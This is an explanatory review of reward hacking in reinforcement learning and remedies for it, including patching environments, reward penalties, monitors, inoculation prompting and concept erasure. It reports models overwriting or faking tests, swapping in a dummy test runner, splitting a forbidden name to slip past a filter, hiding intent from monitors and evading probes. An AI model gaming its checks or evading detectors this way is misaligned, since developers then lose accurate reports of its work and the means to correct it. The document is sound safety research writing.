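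The developers began by cleaning the environments. Building a project with the fix applied can leave traces of the fix, so they deleted build logs, leftover patches, compiled files and caches, including caches outside the project folder. They kept the Git history only up to the starting version. They also isolated the containers, the closed-off spaces in which agents work, from network sources of the fix. They left the other packages each project needs on the machine so that agents could still rebuild it offline.

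The developers then ran a "hack agent" on the cleaned environments. They gave it examples of exploits from the early experiments, and it tried those and searched for new ones. It found many exploits that nobody had seen during training and that the cleaning had missed. The developers fixed the environments and ran the agent again, which exposed more weaknesses. They repeated this until the agent could no longer find an exploit in any environment.

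They kept auditing during training because a model that is still learning may find shortcuts the hack agent missed. When their grader confirmed a hack, they set its reward to zero, a kind of penalty that the next section examines. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout. Each training step used about 25,000 attempts, so if that share applies to the whole batch, a step could include up to 500 confirmed hacks, plus any that the auditors missed.

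This is better than waiting for hacks to appear, because the exploits that the hack agent finds are never rewarded in training. But whether the agent finds an exploit depends partly on its ability. During training, the larger MiMo model's score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long coding tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6. By the end, the trained model might be able to exploit an environment in which the hack agent found nothing at the start. Yudkowsky's worry about testing a patch on today's model applies even within a single training run.

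Outside evidence also suggests that the search was incomplete. Gui cites a 2026 post by Vals AI, a company that evaluates models. According to its title, two-thirds of MiMo-V2.6's coding tasks leak the answer. This is hard to reconcile with the hack agent's results unless the post concerns different environments from the ones the agent cleared. The smaller MiMo model was also among the eight that searched for answers in Gui's sealed environment, so the cleaning did not rid it of the habit.

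### Tests that accept wrong answers

Blocking access to the published fix doesn't make weak tests any stronger. If the hidden tests check only part of the behavior described in the bug report, an agent can earn the reward with a repair that doesn't work. It has more reason to write such a repair once it can no longer copy the published fix.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) measured how often a wrong repair can pass a coding task's tests. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write deliberately wrong repairs designed to pass, then ran each project's own tests on them. A task counted as hackable if at least one wrong repair passed. In a sample from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of repair tasks, 14 of 49 tasks (29%) were hackable. In R2E-Gym, a collection of training environments, 4 of the 16 tasks with a usable result (25%) were hackable.

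The result depends on how hard the attacker tries. On SWE-bench Verified, a single round of attempts exposed nine tasks. Two more rounds, in which the attacker could learn from its failures, exposed another five. The R2E-Gym figure comes from one attempt per task, so the true rate is probably higher. But the samples are small, and all the hackable SWE-bench tasks come from two of the benchmark's twelve projects. A rate of 4 in 16 is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to about 50%.

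Rajan also checked the public results of 134 models on the same 49 tasks. Among tasks that programmers had rated as equally difficult, the models scored 14 percentage points higher on the hackable ones, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.8 to 16.5. This is consistent with models benefiting from weak tests. But the interval is too narrow, because it treats the models as independent evidence when they all took the same tasks. If the 14 hackable tasks are easier in a way that the ratings missed, nearly every model will show the gap.

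The tests were also hard to repair. Rajan asked an AI model to write extra tests that would catch wrong solutions, but 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result failed on the correct solution. One, for the web framework Django, required a function to do the opposite of its job. Another AI model had judged the tests by reading them without running them, and had approved 10 of the 11 repaired tasks. When Rajan discarded every test that failed on the correct solution, only 3 of the 11 repaired tasks remained. Letting the test-writing model try again raised that number to 9.

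A defective test is worse than a useless patch because it takes the reward away from honest work and may leave a hack as the behaviour with the highest reward. In the earlier table, honest work earned the highest reward only because no patch lowered its score. Running every new test against a known correct solution takes little effort, and developers who patch tests automatically need to do it.

### SocioHack's growing list of patches

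Unlike repair tasks, laws, contracts and platform rules usually don't come with a correct solution to check against. Wei Liu, Xinyi Mou and colleagues studied patching in such settings with SocioHack, the simulated environments from *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*.

SocioHack contains 72 rule systems. Of these, 32 are based on real regulations with loopholes that people had exploited and authorities had later closed. The researchers removed the amendments that closed the loopholes and kept them as an answer key. Another 20 are synthetic, with planted loopholes, and the last 20 move those synthetic systems to invented worlds, such as a magical academy.

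Each round of training works as follows:

1. The model reads the rules, the scoring system and all the patches so far, then writes six plans. It can't see the list of actions that the simulator recognises, or the effects of those actions.
2. A second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, acts as the simulator. It translates each plan into actions, works out the consequences and calculates a score.
3. A plan that breaks a patch gets no reward. Any other valid plan gets 0.5, or 1 if it beats the best score so far, plus up to 1 more for its rank among the six.
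4. Gemini writes a patch against each successful exploit and adds it to the list. Reinforcement learning updates the model, and the next round begins.

The model gets extra reward for beating the record, but the patches block whatever method set it. This set-up therefore favours new exploits more strongly than ordinary training would, even though nobody tells the model to look for loopholes.

A standard run produces 60 plans over ten rounds. Liu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with three search methods that had the same budget but did not change the model's weights. Recall is the percentage of the answer key that a method's plans matched, averaged over environments. Precision is the percentage of its plans that matched something in the key.

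| Method | Recall, historical | Precision, historical | Recall, synthetic | Recall, invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 separate plans, no patches | 53.75 | 84.34 | 44.15 | **60.60** |
| Repeated prompting with the patch list | 42.81 | 79.32 | 46.46 | 50.92 |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44 | 78.73 | **52.39** | 59.49 |
| Reinforcement learning | **61.25** | **90.85** | 51.95 | 52.10 |

Repeated prompting is the most informative comparison because that model also saw a growing patch list and differed mainly in not being trained. Training raised recall on the historical rules by 18 points. When a patch blocks a plan, a model with fixed weights tends to write something close to what it would have written anyway, whereas training moves the model to a different plan.

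Much of the 61.25% may not come from training, however. Before reinforcement learning, the model matched 53.75% of the key just by writing 60 plans, so it could already propose most of these loopholes, perhaps because its pretraining data described them. Reinforcement learning also had no lead outside the historical set, and in the invented worlds it scored 8.5 points below the 60 separate plans. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the planted loopholes, which leave little to discover once the model has found the main one.

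The researchers also tested whether heavier penalties would help. Each scoring system includes losses as well as gains; in the social-media environment, for example, the score drops by 100 points when an account is suspended. They multiplied the losses by factors from 0 to 20 and left the gains unchanged. Heavier penalties delayed the first successful loophole, but recall barely changed.

The formula R(x) − P(x) explains why. At a factor of 20, the penalty for a suspension is 2,000 points, but a plan that never leads to a suspension loses nothing extra.

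Still, the experiment understates what penalties can do. Rewards depended partly on rank, so a plan that came last of six got the same rank bonus whether it had lost 100 points or 2,000. Recall also counts a loophole as found if it turns up even once, so the flat line can't show whether heavier penalties made exploits rarer.

The 100-round runs mentioned earlier covered five of the historical environments. The model found 219 distinct loopholes, and the patch lists grew to 198 entries. Patching made the exploits less rewarding. Scores peaked by round 50 in every environment, and by round 12 in three of them, then declined in four of the five. But the model kept looking for exploits, and its later plans often reused an exploit's mechanism while fitting the wording of the patches.

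The airline environment shows the difference between a loophole's mechanism and its wording. A flight from A to C with a change at B can cost less than a flight from A to B, so a traveller who wants to reach B can buy the longer ticket and leave at the connection. One of the model's plans also advised carrying only hand luggage and keeping frequent-flyer accounts off unusual bookings, both of which help the traveller avoid the airline's countermeasures. An airline can make rules about luggage, accounts and skipped flights without removing the price difference that makes the trick worthwhile. A fare rule that the longer ticket can never cost less than the shorter one would close the loophole.

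Gemini wrote the patches in these experiments, so the long runs partly test one AI model's skill at writing rules. A better patch writer might have closed more of the mechanisms.

Gemini was also the simulator and the judge. Its matches agreed with human labels on 93 of 100 sampled pairs, though it sometimes credited a plan that merely obeyed the amendment. People accepted its reading of the actions in about 90% of a sample. This accuracy is enough to trust the broad pattern, but it is little evidence of how an exploit would fare against a real regulator. The researchers trained the main model and four others, which reached between 46% and 52% recall. All five have openly available weights, and the strongest closed models might behave differently.

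### A toolkit of hacks

A model's behavior after a patch also depends on what it learned from hacking. It may have learned a set of tricks, or it may have learned to look for whatever earns reward. Developers can hope to block every hack the model would try only in the first case.

*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, by Yudelson and Ivanov, provides the most direct evidence. They trained two open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on varied coding tasks with exploitable rewards, using only reinforcement learning and never telling the models that exploits existed. The models learned to overwrite tests, copy the expected outputs and end programs early with a success signal, among other hacks.

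Some of these hacks got around deliberate obstacles. Yudelson and Ivanov had built one group of tasks so that no single hack would work on all of them, but GPT-OSS found one that did. Every test reported its result through the same kind of success signal, so the model replaced the program that runs commands with a dummy that always signals success. Kimi got past a filter on its code by writing a forbidden name as two halves and joining them. An agent could presumably use the same trick on a web address to get past the Qwen team's rule.

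In unfamiliar environments, both models tried to hack more often than they had before training, but they often stopped after trying the first exploit they thought of. In a maze task, they rarely looked for the file that calculated the reward, but they exploited it when they found it. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a set of hacks and a slight preference for using them, but not a general drive to seek reward. They also found almost no sign of wider misbehaviour such as sabotage.

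If this is right, it's encouraging for anyone closing loopholes. A model that has learned ten tricks can get around a patch against one of them by using another, but it may have none left once the environment blocks all ten.

There are several reasons not to rely on it too heavily. Nearly all the training tasks involved software, and Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that they may have trained too little. They also slightly penalized length, which may have discouraged the models from exploring. The choice of model matters too. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that a tendency to hack carries over from one coding problem to another much more readily in GPT-OSS models than in Qwen 3 models.

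Commercial models also seem more persistent. The DeepSeek model in Gui's experiment tried one method after another before giving up. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by the evaluator METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one set of coding tasks, using various elaborate methods to steal the grading material. That could still be a toolkit, only a much larger one, but developers would find it hard to tell a large enough toolkit from a general drive.

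### When a patch is enough

Patching works best when a hack depends on something that can reach the agent by only a few routes. For example, an agent can get the published fix for a bug only from the project's stored history, elsewhere on the disk, the network or the model's memory of its training data. Developers can block the first three routes, but they can't do much about memory except choose bugs that the model hasn't seen. Weak tests are a harder problem, because nobody can list all the wrong programs that might pass them.

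A repair should also remove whatever makes the routes work. The Qwen team's rule blocks commands that look a certain way, while Xiaomi's isolation was meant to block newer packages, downloaded files and fresh copies of the project whatever command the agent types. Isolation may take more work to set up, because developers have to supply everything the agent needs for honest work. For the dummy program that always signalled success, the equivalent repair is to run the tests on a separate machine that the agent has never touched.

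After each repair, developers should search for loopholes again, using an attacker at least as capable as the model in training. They should keep searching during training, since the model keeps improving, and check that honest solutions still earn their reward. They should also count failed attempts. An agent that keeps searching Git's storage gets no reward for it in a project where the answer has been removed, but it will probably find the answer in the next project where it hasn't been.

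## Changing the reward or the prompt to discourage reward hacking

Developers can close the loopholes in a coding environment because those loopholes lie in files, tests and network connections. A counselling reply or a short story has no tests, so its reward usually comes from another model's score, and the loopholes are that model's scoring errors. Developers can respond by changing the reward, or by changing the instructions in the training prompts so that the hack doesn't become a general habit.

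### Reward models and their mistakes

A preference reward model, like the one in the earlier chatbot example, learns its scores from pairs of answers in which people marked the better one. The usual formula, called the Bradley–Terry model, turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the score, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) converts any number to one between 0 and 1. If A and B have the same score, the probability that people prefer A is 50%. It rises to about 73% if A scores 1 point higher than B, and to about 88% if A scores 2 points higher. Training adjusts the reward model until it gives high probabilities to the choices people made.

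Reward models can learn shortcuts, as the image classifiers did. If warm replies in the data often open with "Okay", the reward model may reward the word as well as the warmth. The policy writes several replies to each prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the average for that prompt, so the policy learns to open every reply with "Okay".

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, recorded this kind of drift. They trained a Qwen model with 35 billion weights to write a counsellor's next reply, using a reward model built from the preferences of clinical psychologists. The share of replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. In a second task, almost every short story came to include the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The model also developed habits in its reasoning,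 which the reward model never scored. By the end of training, 59% of the reasoning texts for stories named the online forum the prompts came from, up from 1%.

Baldo and colleagues measured quality separately with outside benchmarks. For counselling they used MindEval, in which the model talks with simulated patients and a judge model rates the conversations from 1 to 6. The ratings rose and then fell, while the reward model's score kept rising.

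### How Dynalize adds penalties

Baldo and colleagues' remedy, Dynalize, keeps the reward model and adds penalties as training goes on:

1. At each training step, the policy writes 16 replies to each of 32 prompts, and the reward model scores all 512.
2. Every five steps, a large language model called GLM 5.2 reads 32 replies from the previous step, with their scores. It looks for flaws in the replies that beat the average for their prompt, because training reinforces those.
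3. GLM may propose a penalty, which is a short description of a flaw that a judge can check in a single reply. It has to find the flaw in replies to at least two prompts. A further check drops proposals that overlap with the current list, and each round adds at most one penalty.
4. A smaller language model judges every new reply against the whole list.
5. A penalty leaves the list once no sampled reply triggers it.

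The reward becomes the reward model's score minus 0.5 for each penalty triggered. This is the earlier formula R(x) − P(x), with a P that changes during training.

In one test conversation, a patient under stress says that praying is all they can do. The model trained on the reward model alone opens its reply with "Okay" and ends by asking whether the patient would rather discuss something else or keep going. Dynalize's list has a penalty for filler openings and another for offering the patient a menu of options. Suppose the reward model gives this reply 1.3, and gives 0.9 to a plainer reply that asks what the patient prays for. If the judge flags both flaws, the rewards are:

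- "Okay" reply: 1.3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.3
- plainer reply: 0.9 − 0.5 × 0 = 0.9

If these were the only two replies, the average would fall from 1.1 to 0.6. The "Okay" reply would go from 0.2 above average to 0.3 below it, so training would discourage it instead of reinforcing it.

Because the weight is fixed at 0.5, the penalty outweighs the gain from a pattern that adds 0.2 to the score, but a pattern that adds 0.7 still increases the total reward.

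### What Dynalize achieved

The table compares training with and without Dynalize. "End" is an average over the last 50 of 200 training steps. Scores on the creative writing benchmark range from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Reward model alone | Dynalize |
|---|---|---|
| MindEval, best | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| MindEval, end | 3.39 | 3.84 |
| Creative writing, best | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Creative writing, end | 56.0 | 60.8 |

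Dynalize scored higher than ordinary training on both benchmarks but lower on the reward model, as expected of a successful remedy for reward hacking. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have prevented the decline, but both benchmark scores would still have been lower than Dynalize's.

GLM both wrote the penalties and judged MindEval, so its scores might have been biased towards the kind of reply its penalties encouraged. With two other judges, the gaps at the end of training were 0.46 and 0.64 points, compared with 0.45 with GLM. The rating for natural, unformulaic language rose from 2.52 to 3.66, while the other four ratings rose by only 0.19 to 0.35. Many of the penalties target formulaic language directly. The comparison is also weak evidence because it uses only one run of each kind, and such runs can vary a lot.

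At the end of training, replies from the model trained without penalties showed more than four of the listed counselling patterns on average, compared with fewer than two with Dynalize. This count overstates Dynalize's benefit because training discouraged exactly these patterns, and the count leaves out any pattern that GLM never noticed. Several of the rarer patterns disappeared within a few steps. The most common ones, such as asking several questions at once, persisted at low rates until the end. Perhaps they raised the reward model's score by more than 0.5 in some conversations, or the judge missed some of them.

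### Substitution or late discovery

GLM added 20 penalties during the counselling run, the first at step 5 and the last at step 187. In each round, GLM saw only 32 replies and could add only one penalty, so the list would have grown slowly even if every pattern had been there from the start. The slow growth therefore doesn't by itself show that the model moved to a new trick each time developers blocked an old one.

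The "Okay" habit was a late discovery. It spread at the same pace with and without Dynalize until a penalty targeted it, so the earlier penalties hadn't caused it. The model trained without penalties also developed many of the other listed patterns, so those weren't only substitutes for blocked ones.

Some of the later penalties look more like substitution. Five of the 20, added at steps 25, 57, 102, 162 and 177, target replies that explain the science behind a symptom or exercise when nobody asked. The policy may have kept finding versions of this habit just outside the wording of the last penalty, as the SocioHack models did with their patches. Or GLM may have described the same habit five times and the overlap check missed it, in which case a reply could lose 2.5 points for a single long explanation. To tell these apart, developers could track each pattern in both runs from the first step.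 A substitute should become more common after a related penalty is added, and increase more than it does in the run without penalties.

Baldo and colleagues came closer to testing for substitution when they retrained the reward model. They built about 15,000 new pairs, each matching a high-scoring reply that triggered no penalties with a reply to the same prompt that triggered at least one. They added these to the original set of about 30,000 examples, retrained the reward model, and trained a new policy against it. The policy hacked the new reward model too. MindEval scores again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising, and most of the penalties GLM now proposed differed from the original ones.

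This suggests that the policy replaced its old tricks with new ones. But two runs against the original reward model might also produce different lists of tricks by chance, so a second such run would make the evidence stronger. The result does show that an ordinary accuracy test is a poor guide to how easily a policy can exploit a reward model, since the old and new reward models agreed with people on 78.5% and 78.6% of test pairs.

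Many developers now replace the reward model with a language model that grades answers against a written rubric, but Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that policies can exploit this judge's biases too. Dynalize also depends on a judge, so its penalties are only as good as the judge's ability to recognise the patterns.

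### Penalising hacks or discarding them

When a detector flags a sample, developers can subtract a penalty from its reward or discard the sample so that it has no effect on the weights. A penalty pushes the model away from whatever the detector catches, but it also favours anything that stops the detector from firing. Discarding the sample teaches the model less about the detector, but it doesn't push against the hack, and any hack the detector misses still earns full reward. If the detector also flags too many honest samples, the missed hacks make up a larger share of the remaining samples.

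*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compared the two on Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-weight model. The model earned 0.5 points for programming answers that compiled and 3 more for passing the tests, but it could also redefine the function that ran the tests. Wong and colleagues repeated each experiment with ten seeds, numbers that fix a run's random choices, such as the order of the training problems. They counted a run as hacking if hacks eventually outnumbered correct answers or if the answers degenerated. Without a detector, every run met this definition.

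The detectors were probes, which read the model's internal activity, and language models used as judges. With simple penalties based on either kind of detector, most runs still hacked. Weak penalties had no effect. Stronger and more frequent ones stopped more runs from hacking, but they also gave the model more incentive to evade the detector, and under the harshest scheme 40% of runs ended up giving only wrong answers. When Wong and colleagues discarded the samples that a probe flagged, the models stopped learning to evade the probe, though some still used hacks it had never detected. Discarding the samples that judges flagged brought no benefit.

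A detector's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would work. Wong and colleagues simulated detectors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. Simulated detectors with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real ones that were equally or more accurate. A policy can exploit a real detector's mistakes because the detector makes them repeatedly, while random mistakes have no pattern to exploit. The judges also had similar scores before training, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during it. Adding a second judge may not help much. Training against one judge cut its accuracy by 43%, and three judges not used in the training became 30% to 34% less accurate on the same kind of answers.

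Whether a penalty works also depends on how often honest work succeeds. Take a detector that is right 90% of the time and a penalty of 3 points, and suppose the model solves 35% of the problems it tries honestly. The average rewards are then:

- hacking: 0.5 + 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8
- honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Honest attempts receive more reward than hacking on average, even though the detector wrongly penalises a tenth of them. But on harder problems, where the model succeeds only 10% of the time, an honest attempt receives an average of 0.5, and hacking is again rewarded more. Wong and colleagues' results fit this. When they mixed in easier problems, so that the untrained model could solve 49% of problems instead of 20%, only six of ten runs hacked, even without a detector, and hacking began about 70 steps later.

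Those six runs also show that a single run can be misleading. A developer who trained once on the easier problems would have had a 40% chance of seeing no hacking and might have concluded that reward hacking was solved. With three runs, the chance of seeing no hacking in any of them is about 6%.

An earlier version of the benchmark, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, reported that its best remedies roughly matched training without a loophole. After testing more seeds and more realistic detectors, Wong and colleagues concluded more cautiously that no remedy fully prevented hacking without some loss of performance. Their improved designs combined more sensitive detectors with easier problems, stronger judges and, for probes, discarding. In a medical chat task where the model could earn reward by agreeing with patients' wrong guesses, these designs reduced such agreement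 to the level of a model trained without that incentive. In a biography task, the best judge stopped the model from inventing facts for reward, but the best probe cut the rate by only 9 points.

Detectors that look for signs of intent can also miss cheating. *Countdown-Code* recounts a finding by Baker and colleagues (2025) that a model under stronger training pressure could hide its intent to cheat and keep cheating.

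### When a hack rebounds

Hacking can also disappear for a while with no penalty at all. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, call it a rebound when a model tries to hack, gives up and later returns to hacking with a method that works. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems with the same rewards as in the Qwen3-4B experiments, and gave them permission to rewrite the tests. In all five seeds for each model, training went through three phases:

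- **Failed hacking, up to about step 10.** The models rewrote the tests but left real checks in them, and their own programs failed those checks.
- **Retreat, from about step 10 to step 25.** The models mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success.
- **Rebound, after about step 25.** The models went back to rewriting the tests, this time so that the tests checked nothing. Hacking soon took over.

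A developer who looked only at step 20 would have seen a model that had apparently stopped hacking without any help.

Wu and Tang suspected that honest solutions earned reward too rarely to keep the models from rebounding to hacking. When they used easier problems, Phi never rebounded, but Llama, which is weaker at programming, still did. They also limited how many correct answers could influence each update, and both models rebounded sooner as the limit fell from 50 to 10. This is good evidence for their explanation because the limit changed how much the models could learn from honest success without changing the problems or the hack.

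Their remedy, Advantage Modification, uses the model's internal activity. Wu and Tang wrote pairs of sentences that were alike except that one expressed a willingness to take illegitimate shortcuts, such as closing support tickets without fixing anything. None of the sentences involved programming. The average difference in activity between the two kinds of sentence gave a "shortcut" direction, and they measured how far each attempt's activity pointed that way. If an attempt's reading is z standard deviations above the average for its group, the stronger version of the method changes its reward r to

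r × (1 − 2σ(z)).

A successful hack with a reward of 3.5 and z = 1 ends up with about −1.6. Since σ(z) is more than 0.5 for any positive z, every attempt with an above-average reading loses at least its whole reward, even if it was honest. So the method works only if honest attempts mostly have below-average readings.

They apparently did. Phi's hacking rate fell from 99.9% to 24.9%. Its success rate on programming problems without test access rose from 1.2% to 12.0%, compared with 15.2% for a model that never had test access in training. Llama's hacking rate fell from 78.9% to 15.1%. A simple penalty from a language-model judge reduced hacking nearly as much, to 31.6% for Phi and 23.6% for Llama.

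Even after treatment, Phi hacked in a quarter of its attempts. It is also unclear whether the shortcut reading would stay reliable in longer training. Wu and Tang found that the direction barely changed during ordinary training or training with a loophole, but their models were not rewarded for changing it. Wong and colleagues found that models learn to evade a probe when its reading affects their reward.

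*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* penalises the model for changing how it predicts the words of the prompt, compared with a copy from before training. The penalty doesn't apply to the model's answers. Across three tasks, hacking stayed below 3%, while ordinary training produced rates of up to 100%. The penalty doesn't depend on detecting or describing hacks, so the model can't avoid it just by finding a substitute that looks different from the original hack.

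### Permitting the hack during training

In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to the training prompts that allows or requests the hack, then remove it before releasing the model. The model still hacks during training, but it does so in response to the instruction, so training puts less pressure on it to change what it does when nobody has asked for a hack. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes this as moving the trigger for the bad behaviour outside the prompts the model normally sees.

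*Countdown-Code* gives a model a few numbers to combine into a target. The model returns both its solution and the file that tests it, so it can either solve the puzzle or rewrite the test. Most models didn't learn to hack through reinforcement learning alone. But when the researchers first trained them on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, 1.2% of which happened to cheat, several began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, reached a hacking rate of over 96%.

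The researchers then added an instruction that told the model about the loophole. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B hacked in nearly 100% of attempts while training with this instruction, but hardly hacked at all when it was removed after training.

For Qwen2.5-7B, however, other remedies preserved more of the skill the task was meant to teach. Inoculation held back honest problem-solving early in training, and the skill only partly recovered. Prompts that forbade tampering stopped the hacking quickly, but the stricter one also drove the honest success rate to zero. The flat penalty described earlier did less harm and required only checking whether the model had altered the files. Deleting the cheating examples before any training worked best, with hacking staying near zero and honest success reaching about 78%. Developers can do this only if they can find the bad examples.

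Inoculation has worked less reliably elsewhere. In early runs with Qwen3-4B, some inoculated models rarely hacked once the instruction was removed, but others had learned the hack almost completely. The instruction that best prevented hacking also reduced programming ability the most. Inoculation has worked better against the wider misbehaviour that can follow reward hacking, which a later section covers. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), inoculated models that hacked scored about the same on a measure of this misbehaviour as models that had never learned to hack.

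### A behaviour tied to a prompt

Inoculation leaves the hack in the model's weights but shifts it to a situation that developers don't expect users to create. The *Countdown-Code* models still hacked almost every time when the instruction was present. How well the remedy works therefore depends on which other prompts trigger the hack, and *Countdown-Code* tested only the exact instruction and its absence.

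In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied unwanted personas and broad misbehaviour rather than reward hacking, so their results apply to hacks only by analogy. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography. Models trained without inoculation gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time. The inoculated models were trained on the same answers with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine runs out of ten, this almost eliminated the behaviour when the models were tested without the instruction. When tested with it, those nine models gave the name nearly every time.

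Other wording could also bring the persona back. An instruction to be funny when roleplaying did so up to 90% of the time in some runs and never in others. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could trigger it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) similarly reports that prompts negating the inoculation instruction often still brought out the unwanted behaviour. The models seem to have linked the behaviour to the words of the instruction as much as to its meaning.

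The choice of instruction mattered a great deal. When Dubiński and colleagues inoculated against the same persona with a different sentence, the persona returned only under prompts very close to the original. Training on the model's own outputs, as reinforcement learning does, also helped in some cases. In an experiment with deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 trained on its own outputs gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time under the exact instruction, compared with 21.6% when trained on another model's outputs. Under similar or opposite instructions, the model trained on its own outputs gave no misaligned answers. Qwen3-32B didn't benefit in the same way.

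A developer who inoculates a coding model should therefore expect some ordinary requests to resemble the training instruction closely enough that they might trigger hacking. A user might write "just make the tests pass, I don't care how" without meaning to permit cheating, and a more cautious user might write "do not exploit any loopholes in the tests". The developer needs to measure hacking under prompts like these as well as under a blank prompt.

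## Erasing a concept from a model's internal representations

Developers can also leave the reward alone and edit the information a model works with. Concept erasure tries to edit data or internal representations so that nobody can predict a chosen attribute from them. If nothing in a hiring model's internal activity reveals an applicant's gender, the model can't discriminate by gender, even if doing so would raise its score. This would rule out every substitute that depends on gender, without developers having to list them. But in practice, most erasers remove a concept only in the forms their designers planned for, and a probe or a retrained model can often recover it in another form.

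### Representations as lists of numbers

A neural network turns its input into vectors, or lists of numbers, that its later layers process. BERT, a language model from 2018, turns a short biography into 768 numbers. Even if no single number represents gender, a probe can detect it by combining them. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) found that a small neural network used as a probe could predict a person's gender from BERT's vectors with 99.4% accuracy. They used about 400,000 online biographies, each labelled with a gender and one of 28 professions, from a collection that researchers often use to test erasure methods.

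A company that sorts CVs by profession would want to keep the profession in these vectors and remove the applicant's gender. Researchers also erase concepts to find out what a model relies on, since erasing a concept it relies on should change its behaviour. Hospitals that share vectors computed from X-rays, instead of the X-rays, may want to hide anything the recipient doesn't need to know.

### Linear guardedness and LEACE

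A linear predictor outputs a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector, plus a constant. A constant predictor ignores the vector and always gives the same answer. A representation linearly guards a concept if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor of the concept has a lower average loss than the best constant predictor. With a convex loss, the loss of an averaged prediction is never higher than the average loss of the individual predictions. The losses people normally use to train probes are convex.

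*LEACE* (2023) proves that a representation linearly guards a concept, meaning that no linear predictor of the concept can do better than a constant one, exactly when every class has the same mean vector. Suppose the concept is gender, and women and men have the same mean vector. A linear predictor's average output over each group equals its output at that group's mean vector, so both groups get the same average output. Because the loss is convex, replacing every output with that average can't increase the loss, so a constant predictor does at least as well.

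If the means differ, the best constant predictor can be improved. Tilting it slightly along the line from the men's mean to the women's raises the women's average score relative to the men's, and a small enough tilt lowers the usual classification loss.

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is a formula that makes the means equal while moving the vectors as little as possible:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

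Here μ is the overall mean. W rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction, P picks out the part that varies with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula subtracts only that part. For a concept with two classes, that part lies along a single direction.

After LEACE erased gender from BERT's representations of biographies, linear probes could predict gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Small edits also matter when researchers erase a concept to test how much a model relies on it. Using LEACE to erase information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, at every layer of a LLaMA model with seven billion weights raised the model's error at predicting text from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions had no effect. An older erasure method raised the error to 3.24, which would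 have made the model look more dependent on parts of speech than it is.

### A concept that linear erasure misses

Take a vector with two numbers, x1 and x2, each of which is +1 or −1 at random. The concept is their product.

| x1 | x2 | Concept |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 |

Both classes have a mean of (0, 0), so the vector already linearly guards the concept and LEACE returns the data unchanged. A linear probe trained in the usual way ends up with weights of zero and scores 50%, but multiplying the two numbers recovers the concept every time.

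The guarantee covers loss, not accuracy. A linear classifier that labels the corner (+1, +1) as +1 and the other three as −1 is right 75% of the time. Ordinary training doesn't produce this classifier, because its error on (−1, −1) adds at least as much loss as it removes at the other three corners.

One response is to match more than the means of the classes. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extends the theorem to polynomial predictors, which can also multiply up to N of the numbers together. These predictors do no better than a constant exactly when every such product has the same average in each class. For N = 2, the classes must have the same means and covariances, which describe how pairs of numbers vary together. The example does not meet this condition, because x1 × x2 averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other.

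But adding a third random number, x3, defeats the stricter test. If the concept is x1 × x2 × x3, both classes have the same means and covariances, yet multiplying the three numbers still recovers the concept. The same construction works at every higher N.

### What networks learn after erasure

*LEACE* asked whether a network trained under linear erasure would learn to encode the concept nonlinearly. Some of Fel and colleagues' models later did this when trained against a linear probe.

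Quirke and Belrose erased simple information about the class label from training images, then trained networks to predict the label. Given simplicity bias, losing the easiest patterns should at least delay learning. They trained each network on larger and larger parts of the data and took the area under its loss curve, so a higher number means slower learning. The table shows their results for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, with the pixel values put on a common scale.

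| Network | Unedited | LEACE | ALF-QLEACE | QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain layered network | 7.14 | 8.49 | 8.94 | 11.41 |
| LeNet (early image network) | 5.62 | 6.59 | 6.83 | 8.68 |
| Swin V2 (modern) | 8.18 | 9.00 | 8.67 | 9.08 |
| ConvNeXt V2 (modern) | 5.09 | 5.20 | 4.92 | **1.67** |

LEACE slowed learning across the datasets and networks tested, though its effect on ConvNeXt in this table is within the noise. Widening the networks didn't remove the delay. The networks still learned, because the classes still differed in ways that their means don't capture.

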